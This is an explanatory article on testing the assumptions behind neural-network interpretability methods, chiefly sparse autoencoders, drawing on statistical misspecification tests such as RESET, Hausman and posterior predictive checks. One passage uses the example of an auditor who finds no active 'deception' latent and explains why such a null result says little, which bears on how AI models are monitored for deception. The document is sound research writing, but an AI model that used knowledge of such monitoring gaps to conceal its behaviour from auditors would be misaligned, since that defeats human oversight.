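# Detecting when an interpretability method's assumptions fail

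## What interpretability methods assume, and four ways they go wrong

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The length of this list, often several thousand, is the layer's width. People can't read activations directly, so researchers fit a simpler description to them that assumes something about how the network arranges information. If no description of the assumed kind fits the network well, statisticians call the description misspecified. They have long had tests for misspecification, and some interpretability researchers now want to borrow them.

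### Features, directions and superposition

The usual description begins with features, which are properties of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out how a network might hold them. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength. The idea goes back to word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". For an activation x the assumed model is

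x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength on the present input. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions which add up in this way to give the activation. It allows a feature to be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The model also includes a second claim, that on any one input all but a few of the aⱼ are zero.

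That second claim matters because the number of features m may exceed the width d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than dimensions, a condition called superposition, some directions must overlap. Superposition would explain why single neurons (single entries of the activation) often respond to several unrelated things, since, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Overlap causes interference, in which one feature's presence looks like the faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but represented more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features were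 rare.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single number, x = a₁ − a₂. A decoder that reads the positive part of x as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2 makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Another example in the paper puts three feature directions at 120° to each other in a plane. A decoder can recover any one feature exactly when it is present alone, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which is the same activation as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

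The word "linear" also covers more than one claim. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a single linear map can recover the features' strengths. With k of m features active, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder may use any algorithm, but linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as k². In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes the claim that each feature occupies one dimension from the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that combining features adds their vectors and greater intensity lengthens them. Olah considers linear behaviour more fundamental. Most interpretability work could adapt to a feature that fills a plane, but it would have to start again if addition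 and scaling failed.

### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained network both the directions and the strengths are unknown, and researchers must infer them from activations alone. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns from a large sample of activations at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of non-negative numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

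z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W, b, D and c. Each entry of z, together with its matching column of D, is a latent: the column gives its direction and the entry its strength. A latent is a candidate for a feature. Training lowers the average, over the sample, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

with every column of D held at length one. The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero. TopK SAEs control sparsity by a rule instead, keeping the K largest entries of z and discarding the others. The researcher chooses the number of latents n. Nobody knows the number of features m.

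In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production language model at Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (this average is the L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. They present the method as the natural thing to do if one believes the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. They also call the training loss a proxy for their real goal, interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour.

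### What a reader of SAE results takes on trust

Suppose a report states that a latent is the network's feature for deception and that it did not activate throughout a test. These claims depend on six assumptions in addition to good reconstruction, and any of the six can fail while others hold.

1. Linearity: the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by a strength.
2. Sparsity: only a few features are active on any one input.
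3. Monosemanticity: each latent stands for one concept.
4. Atomicity: the feature behind a latent does not break down into simpler features.
5. A recoverable dictionary: the activations single out the network's own directions, and training finds those and no others.
6. Completeness: the dictionary includes every feature that matters to the behaviour in question.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audit how rarely papers disclose such assumptions and attribute the last four to SAE research. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic.

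A latent can be monosemantic without being atomic, as an example from Leask and colleagues shows. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent is monosemantic because it responds to one describable thing, but it is not atomic because it combines two features. The training loss favours this latent, even though the loss includes a penalty meant to isolate features. If the directions for blue and for square are perpendicular and of length one, two separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent along their sum incurs √2, about 1.41, for the same reconstruction.

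Recovery may still be possible. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the dictionary is unique under three conditions. Activations must follow the additive model exactly, with at most K features active. No combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out. Every set of K features must occur together, at richly varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active entries, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input. In the example, every object is wholly blue or not blue at all, and none has two colours. This breaks the third condition, so the theorem does not rule out the nine-latent dictionary. If blueness and squareness varied independently, one "blue square" latent could not reconstruct an object that was faintly blue and sharply square.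 The disagreement between the two papers therefore depends partly on how freely features vary in real text, which is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist.

The completeness assumption looks weaker. Olah notes in the same *Circuits Updates* that an SAE with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections and recall small coffee shops. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah guesses that the missing features outnumber those found by a factor of 100 or more. This is a rough estimate, but it matters for the inactive deception latent, because an auditor who finds no active latent for a rare behaviour has learned little about whether the network represents that behaviour.

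A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a labelled property from a network's activations. It supports a claim about behaviour only if the property is in a part of the activation that researchers can locate and the network uses the information the probe detects. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and record how the output changes. This method assumes that the patched parts carry the whole effect, that the copying does not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and that the output measure captures the behaviour being studied.

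### Four failures

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported spots in its brain that predicted the emotions on show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study and argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, or rather four problems that often go by the single name of fragility. The paper treats every interpretability method as statistical estimation with three ingredients. There is a class E of admissible explanations (linear probes, say, or sparse dictionaries). There is a distribution μ over the questions about the network that the explanation should answer. And there is a measure D of the error in an answer. An explanation e then has the expected error

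L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Estimation error is the gap between the explanation that a method returned and the best one in its class. It can come from too little data, an unlucky random seed, or careless statistics. The dead salmon fMRI study is an example of careless statistics. If a thousand spots of pure noise are tested at the 5 percent level, about fifty will pass unless someone corrects for the number of tests. In SAEs, one form of estimation error is called the amortization gap. The encoder computes all the strengths in one pass instead of searching for the best sparse code for each activation, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the result may be suboptimal.

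Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the class is poor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures it by the residual risk,

min L(e), over all e in E

which is the smallest expected error that any admissible explanation achieves. More data cannot lower it, because it already refers to the ideal fit. Take activations that lie evenly around a circle, as they might for some cyclic quantity, and let E contain only descriptions with a single direction. The best line through the centre reproduces half the variance, so the residual risk is the other half, permanently. Now widen the class to eight evenly spaced directions, one active at a time with a non-negative strength. The residual risk drops to about 5 percent of the variance, and with sixteen directions to about 1.3 percent. Yet the description still presents the circle as sixteen unrelated things. A high residual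 risk is strong evidence against a class of explanations, whereas a low one is weak evidence in its favour, and weaker still when the class allows millions of latents.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation is a circuit, meaning a list of the nodes that matter. The usual test sets all other nodes to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. It does for A alone, for B alone, and for both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no impartial preference can break it because swapping the two nodes changes nothing. Forcing nodes to chosen values can distinguish the circuits. For example, if we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that lists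 only B predicts 0. Over all such interventions, only the circuit with both nodes makes no errors. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

In the remaining failure, the measurement is accurate but does not support the claim drawn from it. If we add a node to the same toy network that copies X and feeds into nothing else, a probe on that node recovers X perfectly, but it would be false to conclude that the network uses the node to produce its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar case in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A linear probe that reads only the input embeddings, before any later layer has run, accounts for about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates of place names. This shows that the information is available, but not that the model computes a map. Because evidence for one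 kind of claim need not support a stronger one, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature's statistical presence in the activation up to an account that predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

The type of failure a shortfall counts as depends on how the class E is defined. If E contains every sparse code over a dictionary, the amortization gap is estimation error, and a better search would close it. If E contains only the codes that one ReLU encoder can compute, the same gap is part of the residual risk. It helps to state E at the outset because this distinction affects what a researcher should do next.

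### Why a method returns an answer regardless

The software still runs when any of these failures occurs. Training an SAE means lowering a loss, which is possible on any set of vectors, whether or not features of the assumed kind produced them. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions.

Ordinary regression behaves the same way. When x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line for the curve y = x² is y = x − 1/6, which explains 94 percent of the variance. The curvature is visible only in the errors, not in the slope or that percentage. The errors are positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

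Some SAE metrics that seem to support the method's assumptions are consequences of its design. A TopK SAE is built to activate at most K latents on each input, so its low L0 is not evidence that the network's features are sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the common training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the true structure. It cites an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them at K = 20 and 23.4 percent at K = 50. Training produced a dictionary both times, and the experimenters could tell which was better because they had created the features. A language model's true features are unknown, and interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.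 A check on the assumptions therefore has to use evidence that the training objective did not already reward.

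## How statisticians test whether a model's assumptions hold

Least squares optimizes only for a close fit, so statisticians need other evidence to judge whether a regression's assumptions hold. Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *Methodology in Practice*, distinguish primary questions from secondary ones. A primary question is about a quantity within an assumed model, such as whether a slope differs from zero. A secondary question is whether the model's assumptions hold for the data, and answering it requires going outside the model. Statisticians use ordinary standard errors and p-values to answer primary questions, but these can be badly wrong when the assumptions fail.

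Their example is a regression of the population of the United States on the number of pairs of shoes that Spanos's grandmother owned, with one observation for each year from 1955 to 1989. The fit is nearly perfect. R squared, the share of variance that the line reproduces, is 0.995, and the slope is 79.5 standard errors from zero. But both series rose over the years, which violates the model's assumption that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

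Some checks on the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values, do reveal problems. A runs test records whether each residual is higher or lower than the one before it and counts the unbroken stretches of rises or falls. Thirty-five random values would give 23 stretches on average, but these residuals give 18 (p ≈ 0.02). The test can't show which assumption failed. The Durbin-Watson test, which looks for correlation between each error and the one before it, also rejects the model. Many analysts would then add a term for that correlation, but this doesn't fix the underlying problem. The amended regression passes a second Durbin-Watson test and has an R squared of 0.996, and the shoes still look like an excellent predictor. Plots of the two series against time made it obvious that the model had omitted a trend. Once Mayo and Spanos included a time trend and the values from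 the two preceding years, the shoes added nothing (p = 0.82).

An SAE's high score can mislead in the same way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a dictionary can explain 99.96 percent of the variance while missing 33 percent of the variance outside the single direction in which activations vary most.

### What a misspecified model converges to

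Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probability model: choose the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, examined what happens to it when no parameter values are right. The estimate still settles down as data accumulate. Its limit is the member of the family closest to the true distribution, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

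KL(θ) = average, over data X from the true distribution p, of log p(X) − log f(X; θ)

and f(X; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to X. The review *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, by Cosma Shalizi, describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth instead of the truth itself. A stable estimate from a very large sample is therefore no sign that the family contains the truth.

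A further result gives a way to notice the problem. The precision of a maximum likelihood estimate depends on a quantity called the information matrix, and there are two formulas for it. With a single parameter they are

A = − average of the second derivative of log f(X; θ)

B = average of the squared first derivative of log f(X; θ)

both taken at the limiting value of θ. If the model is correct, A equals B. If it is not, they generally differ, and White turned the comparison into a test.

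Suppose a publisher counts the typing errors on each page of a book and fits a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, whose variance must equal its mean θ. The counts actually have mean 4 and variance 12. The estimate of θ converges to 4, so it is still correct about the mean. For the Poisson model, A is 1/θ, which is 0.25 here, and B is the variance of the counts divided by θ², which is 0.75. A and B differ because the model is wrong. With n pages, the model implies a variance of 4/n for the estimate, but the true variance is 12/n. Similarly, White found that in general a misspecified estimator may or may not be right about the parameter of interest, but the standard tests based on it are invalid. B/A² gives the correct figure of 12, and a standard error based on it does not require the Poisson assumption.

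A mismatch between the mean and variance is stronger evidence against a Poisson model than a match is evidence for it. If half of a book's pages have no errors and half have exactly two, the mean and variance are both 1, as they would be under a Poisson distribution with mean 1. But that distribution puts exactly one error on 37 percent of pages, and this book has no such pages.

With k parameters, A and B are matrices with k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries to compare. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) report in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that the test was long little used outside linear regression because it was unstable, possibly due to the large number of comparisons. In their simulations of logistic regression, all the newer versions of the test worked well in larger samples, and those that made fewer comparisons did better. A version that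 compares only selected entries can be more sensitive to a particular kind of error, but can also pass a model that the full comparison would reject.

### Looking for a pattern in the errors

Residual analysis needs less theory. If a regression is correct, its residuals should look like noise, unrelated to the predictors or to each other. *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis* (Ramsey, 1969) showed that various mistakes, including omitted variables and curves of the wrong shape, give the residuals nonzero averages, so they tend to be positive in some parts of the data and negative in others. The paper proposed four tests for such mistakes. The best known is RESET, the regression equation specification error test, which adds powers of the fitted values to the regression as new predictors. If the original equation was right, they should not improve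 the fit by more than chance would.

Fitting a straight line by least squares to only five points on the earlier curve, y = x², gives y = 4x − 2.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Squared fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 196 |

R squared is 0.92, and the residuals have the same pattern as before. When the squared fitted value joins the regression as a second predictor, the new equation is

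y = −1/4 + x + (squared fitted value)/16

and every residual becomes zero.

Real data contain noise, so RESET needs a standard for how much improvement is too much. It uses the statistic

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] ÷ [S₁/(n − k)]

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after the addition, q is the number of added terms, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger equation. If the straight line is correct and the errors are independent and normally distributed, F follows a known distribution. This is the test's null distribution, meaning the range of results to expect when the assumption holds.

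If the five points have measurement errors of −0.5, 1, 0, −1 and 0.5, the fitted line does not change. S₀ is then 16.5, S₁ is 2.5, and F is 11.2, with a p-value of about 0.08. The test does not reject the line at the usual 5 percent level, even though the data came from a parabola. With ten such batches, 50 observations in all, F would be about 263 and the test would clearly reject the line. The p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, but the added term removes 85 percent of the line's squared error in both cases.

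RESET can also miss a curve no matter how much data there is. If the five points move to x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, the best line is flat, with a fitted value of 2 everywhere, and the residuals are again 2, −1, −2, −1, 2. The squared fitted value is 4 at every point, so adding it to an equation that already has a constant doesn't improve the fit, and RESET detects nothing. A plot of the residuals against x would show the same curve as before. With a single predictor, this failure requires an exactly flat line, and noise that tilted the line even slightly would restore the test. With several predictors, RESET can miss a curve even when the fitted values vary. If y = x₁ + x₂² and x₂ is spread evenly around zero and unrelated to x₁, the fitted values follow x₁ alone, and their squares carry almost no information about the curve in x₂.

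The documentation of PanelBox, a statistics package, warns that a regression can pass RESET and still lack an important predictor. If the missing variable rises in a straight line with x, the points still follow a straight line, so RESET detects no curvature even though the slope is wrong.

Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, defend testing a model on the same data used to fit it, which some critics call double counting. They argue that fitting and testing can use separate information. When the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the estimates of the mean and variance are statistically independent of the suitably scaled residuals. The estimates contain all the information in the data about the mean and variance, so the residuals can be used as evidence about the model.

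### Comparing estimates that should agree

A wrong slope leaves no trace in the residuals if the points still lie along a straight line, so detecting it takes a second estimate. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, proposed a test that uses two estimators of the same quantity. One of them, b₀, is efficient, meaning that it has the smallest possible variance, provided that the assumptions hold. If they fail, it is biased. The other, b₁, is less precise but remains correct under the failure in question. The test measures whether they differ by more than chance allows:

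m = (b₁ − b₀)ᵀ [V(b₁) − V(b₀)]⁻¹ (b₁ − b₀)

V stands for the variance, or for the matrix of variances and covariances when b₀ and b₁ contain several coefficients. If the assumptions hold, m approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient compared.

The variance of a difference normally involves a covariance that is awkward to compute. Hausman proved that the covariance between b₀ and the difference b₁ − b₀ must be zero when the assumptions hold. If it weren't, adding a small multiple of the difference to b₀ would reduce its variance without changing its average, which is impossible because b₀ already has the smallest variance. The variance of b₁ is therefore the variance of b₀ plus that of the difference, so subtracting the variance of b₀ from that of b₁ gives the variance of the difference.

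Suppose an economist estimates how much household spending rises with income, but people misreport their incomes. Random misreporting pulls the least-squares slope towards zero. An instrument, which is a variable related to true income but not to the reporting errors, can give an estimate without this bias. If least squares gives 0.50 with a standard error of 0.03, and the instrument gives 0.62 with a standard error of 0.05, then m = 0.12²/(0.05² − 0.03²) = 9, with a p-value of about 0.003, and the economist should distrust the least-squares figure. With an instrument so weak that its standard error was 0.20, the same gap would give m = 0.37, which is too small to be evidence of misreporting.

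Hausman's simple formula requires one estimator to be efficient. The encyclopedia article *Hausman Tests* describes a later extension by White in which neither estimator has to be efficient, or correct when the model is wrong. The researcher then has to calculate the covariance between the estimators, which Hausman's formula avoids. Both estimators may also share a false assumption and give the same wrong answer.

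The Sargan–Hansen test, which grew out of work by the economists Denis Sargan and Lars Peter Hansen, extends the idea of agreement from pairs of estimates to whole sets of conditions. A model often implies that several averages should be zero. One condition per unknown parameter is enough to estimate the parameters, and any others are surplus restrictions that the data may contradict. If ḡ is the list of sample averages and S is the estimated covariance matrix of the terms that they average, the test statistic is

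J = n ḡᵀ S⁻¹ ḡ

at the parameter values that make J as small as possible. When all the conditions hold, J follows approximately a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of surplus restrictions. For the Poisson model of typing errors, the average of X − θ should be zero, and so should the average of (X − θ)² − θ. That makes two conditions for one unknown. In the first book the mean requires θ = 4, where the other average is 12 − 4 = 8, and no other θ satisfies both conditions. In the book whose pages have either no errors or two, θ = 1 satisfies both exactly, and the test passes a model that is plainly wrong.

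In *Maximum Likelihood Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests*, Newey (1985) studied the power of tests built on moment conditions, meaning their probability of detecting an actual error. Choosing the conditions means choosing which errors to look for. Several instruments that share a flaw will also agree with each other, so their agreement does not show that they are valid.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

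The book with no single-error pages is easy to catch by counting the single-error pages. Posterior predictive checks allow a researcher to use any such feature of the data as a test. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed the method within Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution over the parameters combines with the data to give a posterior distribution. The researcher draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a new data set of the same size from the model, and computes a chosen statistic T. After many repetitions, the posterior predictive p-value is

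p = the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data

A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces this feature of the data. For 50 pages of the second book, simulated data would contain about 18 pages with a single error, and almost every simulation would contain at least one such page. The result depends on the choice of T. If T were the average number of errors per page, about half of the simulations would exceed the real value, because the model was fitted to reproduce that average.

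Gelman and colleagues also let T depend on the unknown parameters, so it directly measures the distance between the data and the model. They then compare each simulated data set with the real one at the same parameter value.

Their approach simulates data from the posterior, whereas one that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980 simulates from the prior. In their illustration, 100 observations have an average of 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1, and the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. The largest absolute value exceeds 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 datasets simulated from the posterior, so the observed value is unremarkable. If the prior had let the mean lie anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000, Box's check would have produced simulated values in the tens of thousands, and 8.1 would have looked extraordinary. His check tests the prior along with the rest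 of the model, which is useful only if the researcher takes the prior seriously.

One of the paper's cases is fairly close to an SAE. In positron emission tomography, a scanner counts gamma rays in thousands of detector bins, and software reconstructs an image of the brain from the counts. The image has more pixels than there are bins, and no pixel may be negative. For one data set with 22,464 bins, the standard measure of misfit was about 30,000, clearly above the acceptable limit of roughly 23,000. If an improved model lowered it to 20,000, nobody could look up whether that was good enough. The usual reference distribution depends on how many free parameters the fit used, and that number isn't obvious for a large set of non-negative pixels. An SAE has the same problem, because its strengths are non-negative and it usually has more latents than dimensions. Simulation avoids the problem by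 generating the reference distribution from the model.

Statisticians disagree about how to read the resulting p-values. *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, which Gelman posted in 2014, covers a dispute over calibration. A calibrated test at the 5 percent level rejects a correct model 5 percent of the time, and posterior predictive checks may reject it less often because the data have already shaped the simulations. Gelman sees no calibration problem, since the p-value is simply the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data. How to read a p-value depends on whether the aim is to reject models at a known rate or to explore where they fit badly. Gelman, Meng and Stern had the second aim. They wrote that virtually all models are wrong and recommended test statistics related to the model's intended use. For example, a model may estimate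 a population's median very well but its total poorly. They also wanted researchers to report known defects, since those defects may matter more for the next user's purpose.

### What a passed test is worth

A model that passes has passed only the tests that someone ran, and how strongly those results support it depends on what Mayo and Spanos call severity. A hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. Suppose George steps on several scales before and after a trip to Paris, and none shows a change, although all of them respond when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. This is good evidence that any weight he gained is too small for the scales to detect. If the scales always showed the same number, the readings would have been the same but would not have been evidence.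 Like those stuck scales, RESET had no chance of detecting that the straight line was wrong when the curve was centred on zero.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test and its result, so the same result can support a weak claim well and a stronger one poorly. In an example from *Error Statistics*, 100 observations with a known standard deviation of 2 have an average of 0.4, two standard errors above zero. The claim that the true mean exceeds 0.2 has a severity of 0.84, which is the probability of getting a lower average if the true mean were 0.2. The claim that the true mean exceeds 0.5 has a severity of about 0.3.

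The same calculation shows why statistical significance means less in large samples. Suppose the sample average is always 1.96 standard errors above zero, just enough to reject a mean of zero. The severity of the claim that the mean exceeds 0.2 is then 0.895 with 50 observations, 0.831 with 100 and 0.115 with 1,000. With 1,000 observations, an average only slightly above zero is significant, but it is poor evidence that the mean exceeds 0.2.

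Passing a test of a model's assumptions rules out only the departures that the test would probably have detected. Mayo and Spanos therefore recommend starting with plots that suggest where to look, then running several tests that rely on different assumptions. If a model passes them all, it would be a strange coincidence if every test had missed the same serious fault. Even then, they conclude only that the model is reliable for the statistical inferences at hand. It need not describe how the phenomenon really works.

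### What changes when the object is a neural network

Most of these tests need a probability model, and an SAE usually lacks one. SAE training uses a single list of strengths for each activation, whereas a likelihood for the dictionary would average over all the lists that might have produced it. This difference remains even if the squared error in the SAE's loss is interpreted as normally distributed noise and the sparsity penalty as a prior that favours small strengths. Size is also an obstacle, because a decoder with a million latents in 4,000 dimensions has 4 billion parameters, and a full information matrix test would compare about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) proposes a variant whose latents act as components of a mixture model, a standard kind of probability model, so likelihood-based tests may be easier to adapt to it.

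*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) suggests checking one assumption from the dictionary alone by computing the decoder's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds twice the number of latents active at once, the fitted model is identifiable within a stated class of sparse models. This does not show that the network belongs to that class. A large dictionary also has too many sets of directions to check one by one.

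Statistical significance is almost useless for judging a model's fit when researchers can collect billions of activations. With a billion independent activations, a correlation of 0.0001 between the residuals and some property of the input is more than three standard errors from zero, yet it accounts for only a hundred-millionth of the variance. No sparse linear model is likely to be exactly right, so every one will fail some test at this scale. It is more useful to measure how far the data depart from the model and judge whether the departure is large enough to affect the claim being made. The effective sample may also be smaller than the number of activations, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

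Researchers who screen thousands of neurons or latents also have to correct for the number of tests, as with the dead salmon's brain scan. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says statisticians could still develop suitable corrections for circuit research. It also finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

Despite these difficulties, interpretability researchers can experiment more freely than economists, who can't rerun the American population from 1955 to 1989. Researchers with access to a network can run it again on new inputs, train a second SAE on the same activations, or set an internal value and watch the output. This makes resampling attractive. Mayo and Spanos note that where theory provides no null distribution, researchers can build one by simulating data under the assumption and recording how the statistic varies. *The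 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this by applying the same interpretability method to many networks with random weights, which shows what results to expect when training has produced nothing to find. For probes, the test removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the reported effects.

Researchers can also put error bars on the results of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Some of these intervals remain valid even if a researcher uses the incoming results to decide when to stop, or steers the experiment towards suspected failures. The intervals show how precisely researchers have measured the average, but not whether they chose the right inputs and interventions.

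The table pairs each test with its nearest counterpart for neural networks. "Worked" means that someone has set out how the statistic behaves when the assumption holds, so a p-value has a definite meaning. "Analogy" means that the comparison is informative but no one has set out that behavior. For instance, comparing two SAEs trained on the same activations resembles Hausman's test. Delisle and Tan found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another, but there is no formula for converting that result into a p-value.

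| Test in statistics | Counterpart for a neural network | Null distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Information matrix test | Compare the uncertainty implied by the curvature of an SAE's loss with the variation between SAEs trained on fresh samples | Analogy: the usual SAE has no likelihood |
| Residual analysis and runs test | Look for structure in the part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild | Analogy, unless the researcher specifies what pure noise would look like |
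| RESET | Add nonlinear terms to a probe or decoder and measure the improvement | Worked for a least-squares probe with independent, normal errors; analogy for an SAE |
| Hausman test | Compare dictionaries from different seeds, sizes or training methods | Analogy: no SAE is known to be an efficient estimator |
| Sargan–Hansen test | Estimate a latent's effect from some interventions and check it against others that should give the same value | Analogy |
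| Posterior predictive check | Simulate activations from the fitted dictionary and compare them with real ones | Analogy until someone specifies a distribution for the strengths; simulation can then supply one |
| Resampling test | Apply the same method to networks with random weights | Worked for probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Severity assessment | Plant a known feature or fault and count how often the method finds it | Not needed: the experiment measures the detection rate directly |

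## What the reconstruction error reveals

Residual analysis is the easiest test in the table to apply to an SAE. The residual, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the sparse linear model were correct and well estimated, e would be a small amount of noise whose length did not depend on the text. Replacing x with x̂ in the network would then change the output no more than adding random noise of the same length to x. Deciding what kind of random noise to use for this comparison is the hard part.

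### How much the error disturbs the network

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested the last of these predictions on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. He replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but this did not explain the larger change, because rescaling an activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect.

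Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random vectors spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If a network used only a quarter of its dimensions, only a quarter of a random error's squared length would lie in dimensions that could affect the output. For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two random vectors generated with the same covariance as real activations. Against this baseline, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful. The two had nearly equal effects at layer 6, although the match varied considerably between layers.

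This explains the gap but does not show that the errors are harmless. Lee and Heimersheim point out that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between two real activations is a combination of feature directions. Noise with the same covariance resembles such a difference, so an error that does as much damage as this noise may well contain features that the SAE missed.

Some of the harm comes from the training objective, which penalizes errors equally in all directions, whether or not the network uses them. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a penalty for changing the network's predictions during the last 25 million tokens of training, a few percent of a typical training run. This closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how poorly a network predicts the next token. Other repairs, such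 as small linear corrections, gave similar gains, but combining them added little. Karvonen infers that they all correct the same easily fixed source of error. The tuned SAEs did better on some tests of their latents and worse on others, so making the error less harmful does not guarantee better features.

The damage also depends on depth. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) found that reconstructions at later layers preserve the output much better. It suggests that either the SAEs at early layers are worse or the many layers that follow amplify a small error.

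Even small reconstruction errors can make a model's predictions much worse. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an OpenAI result in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

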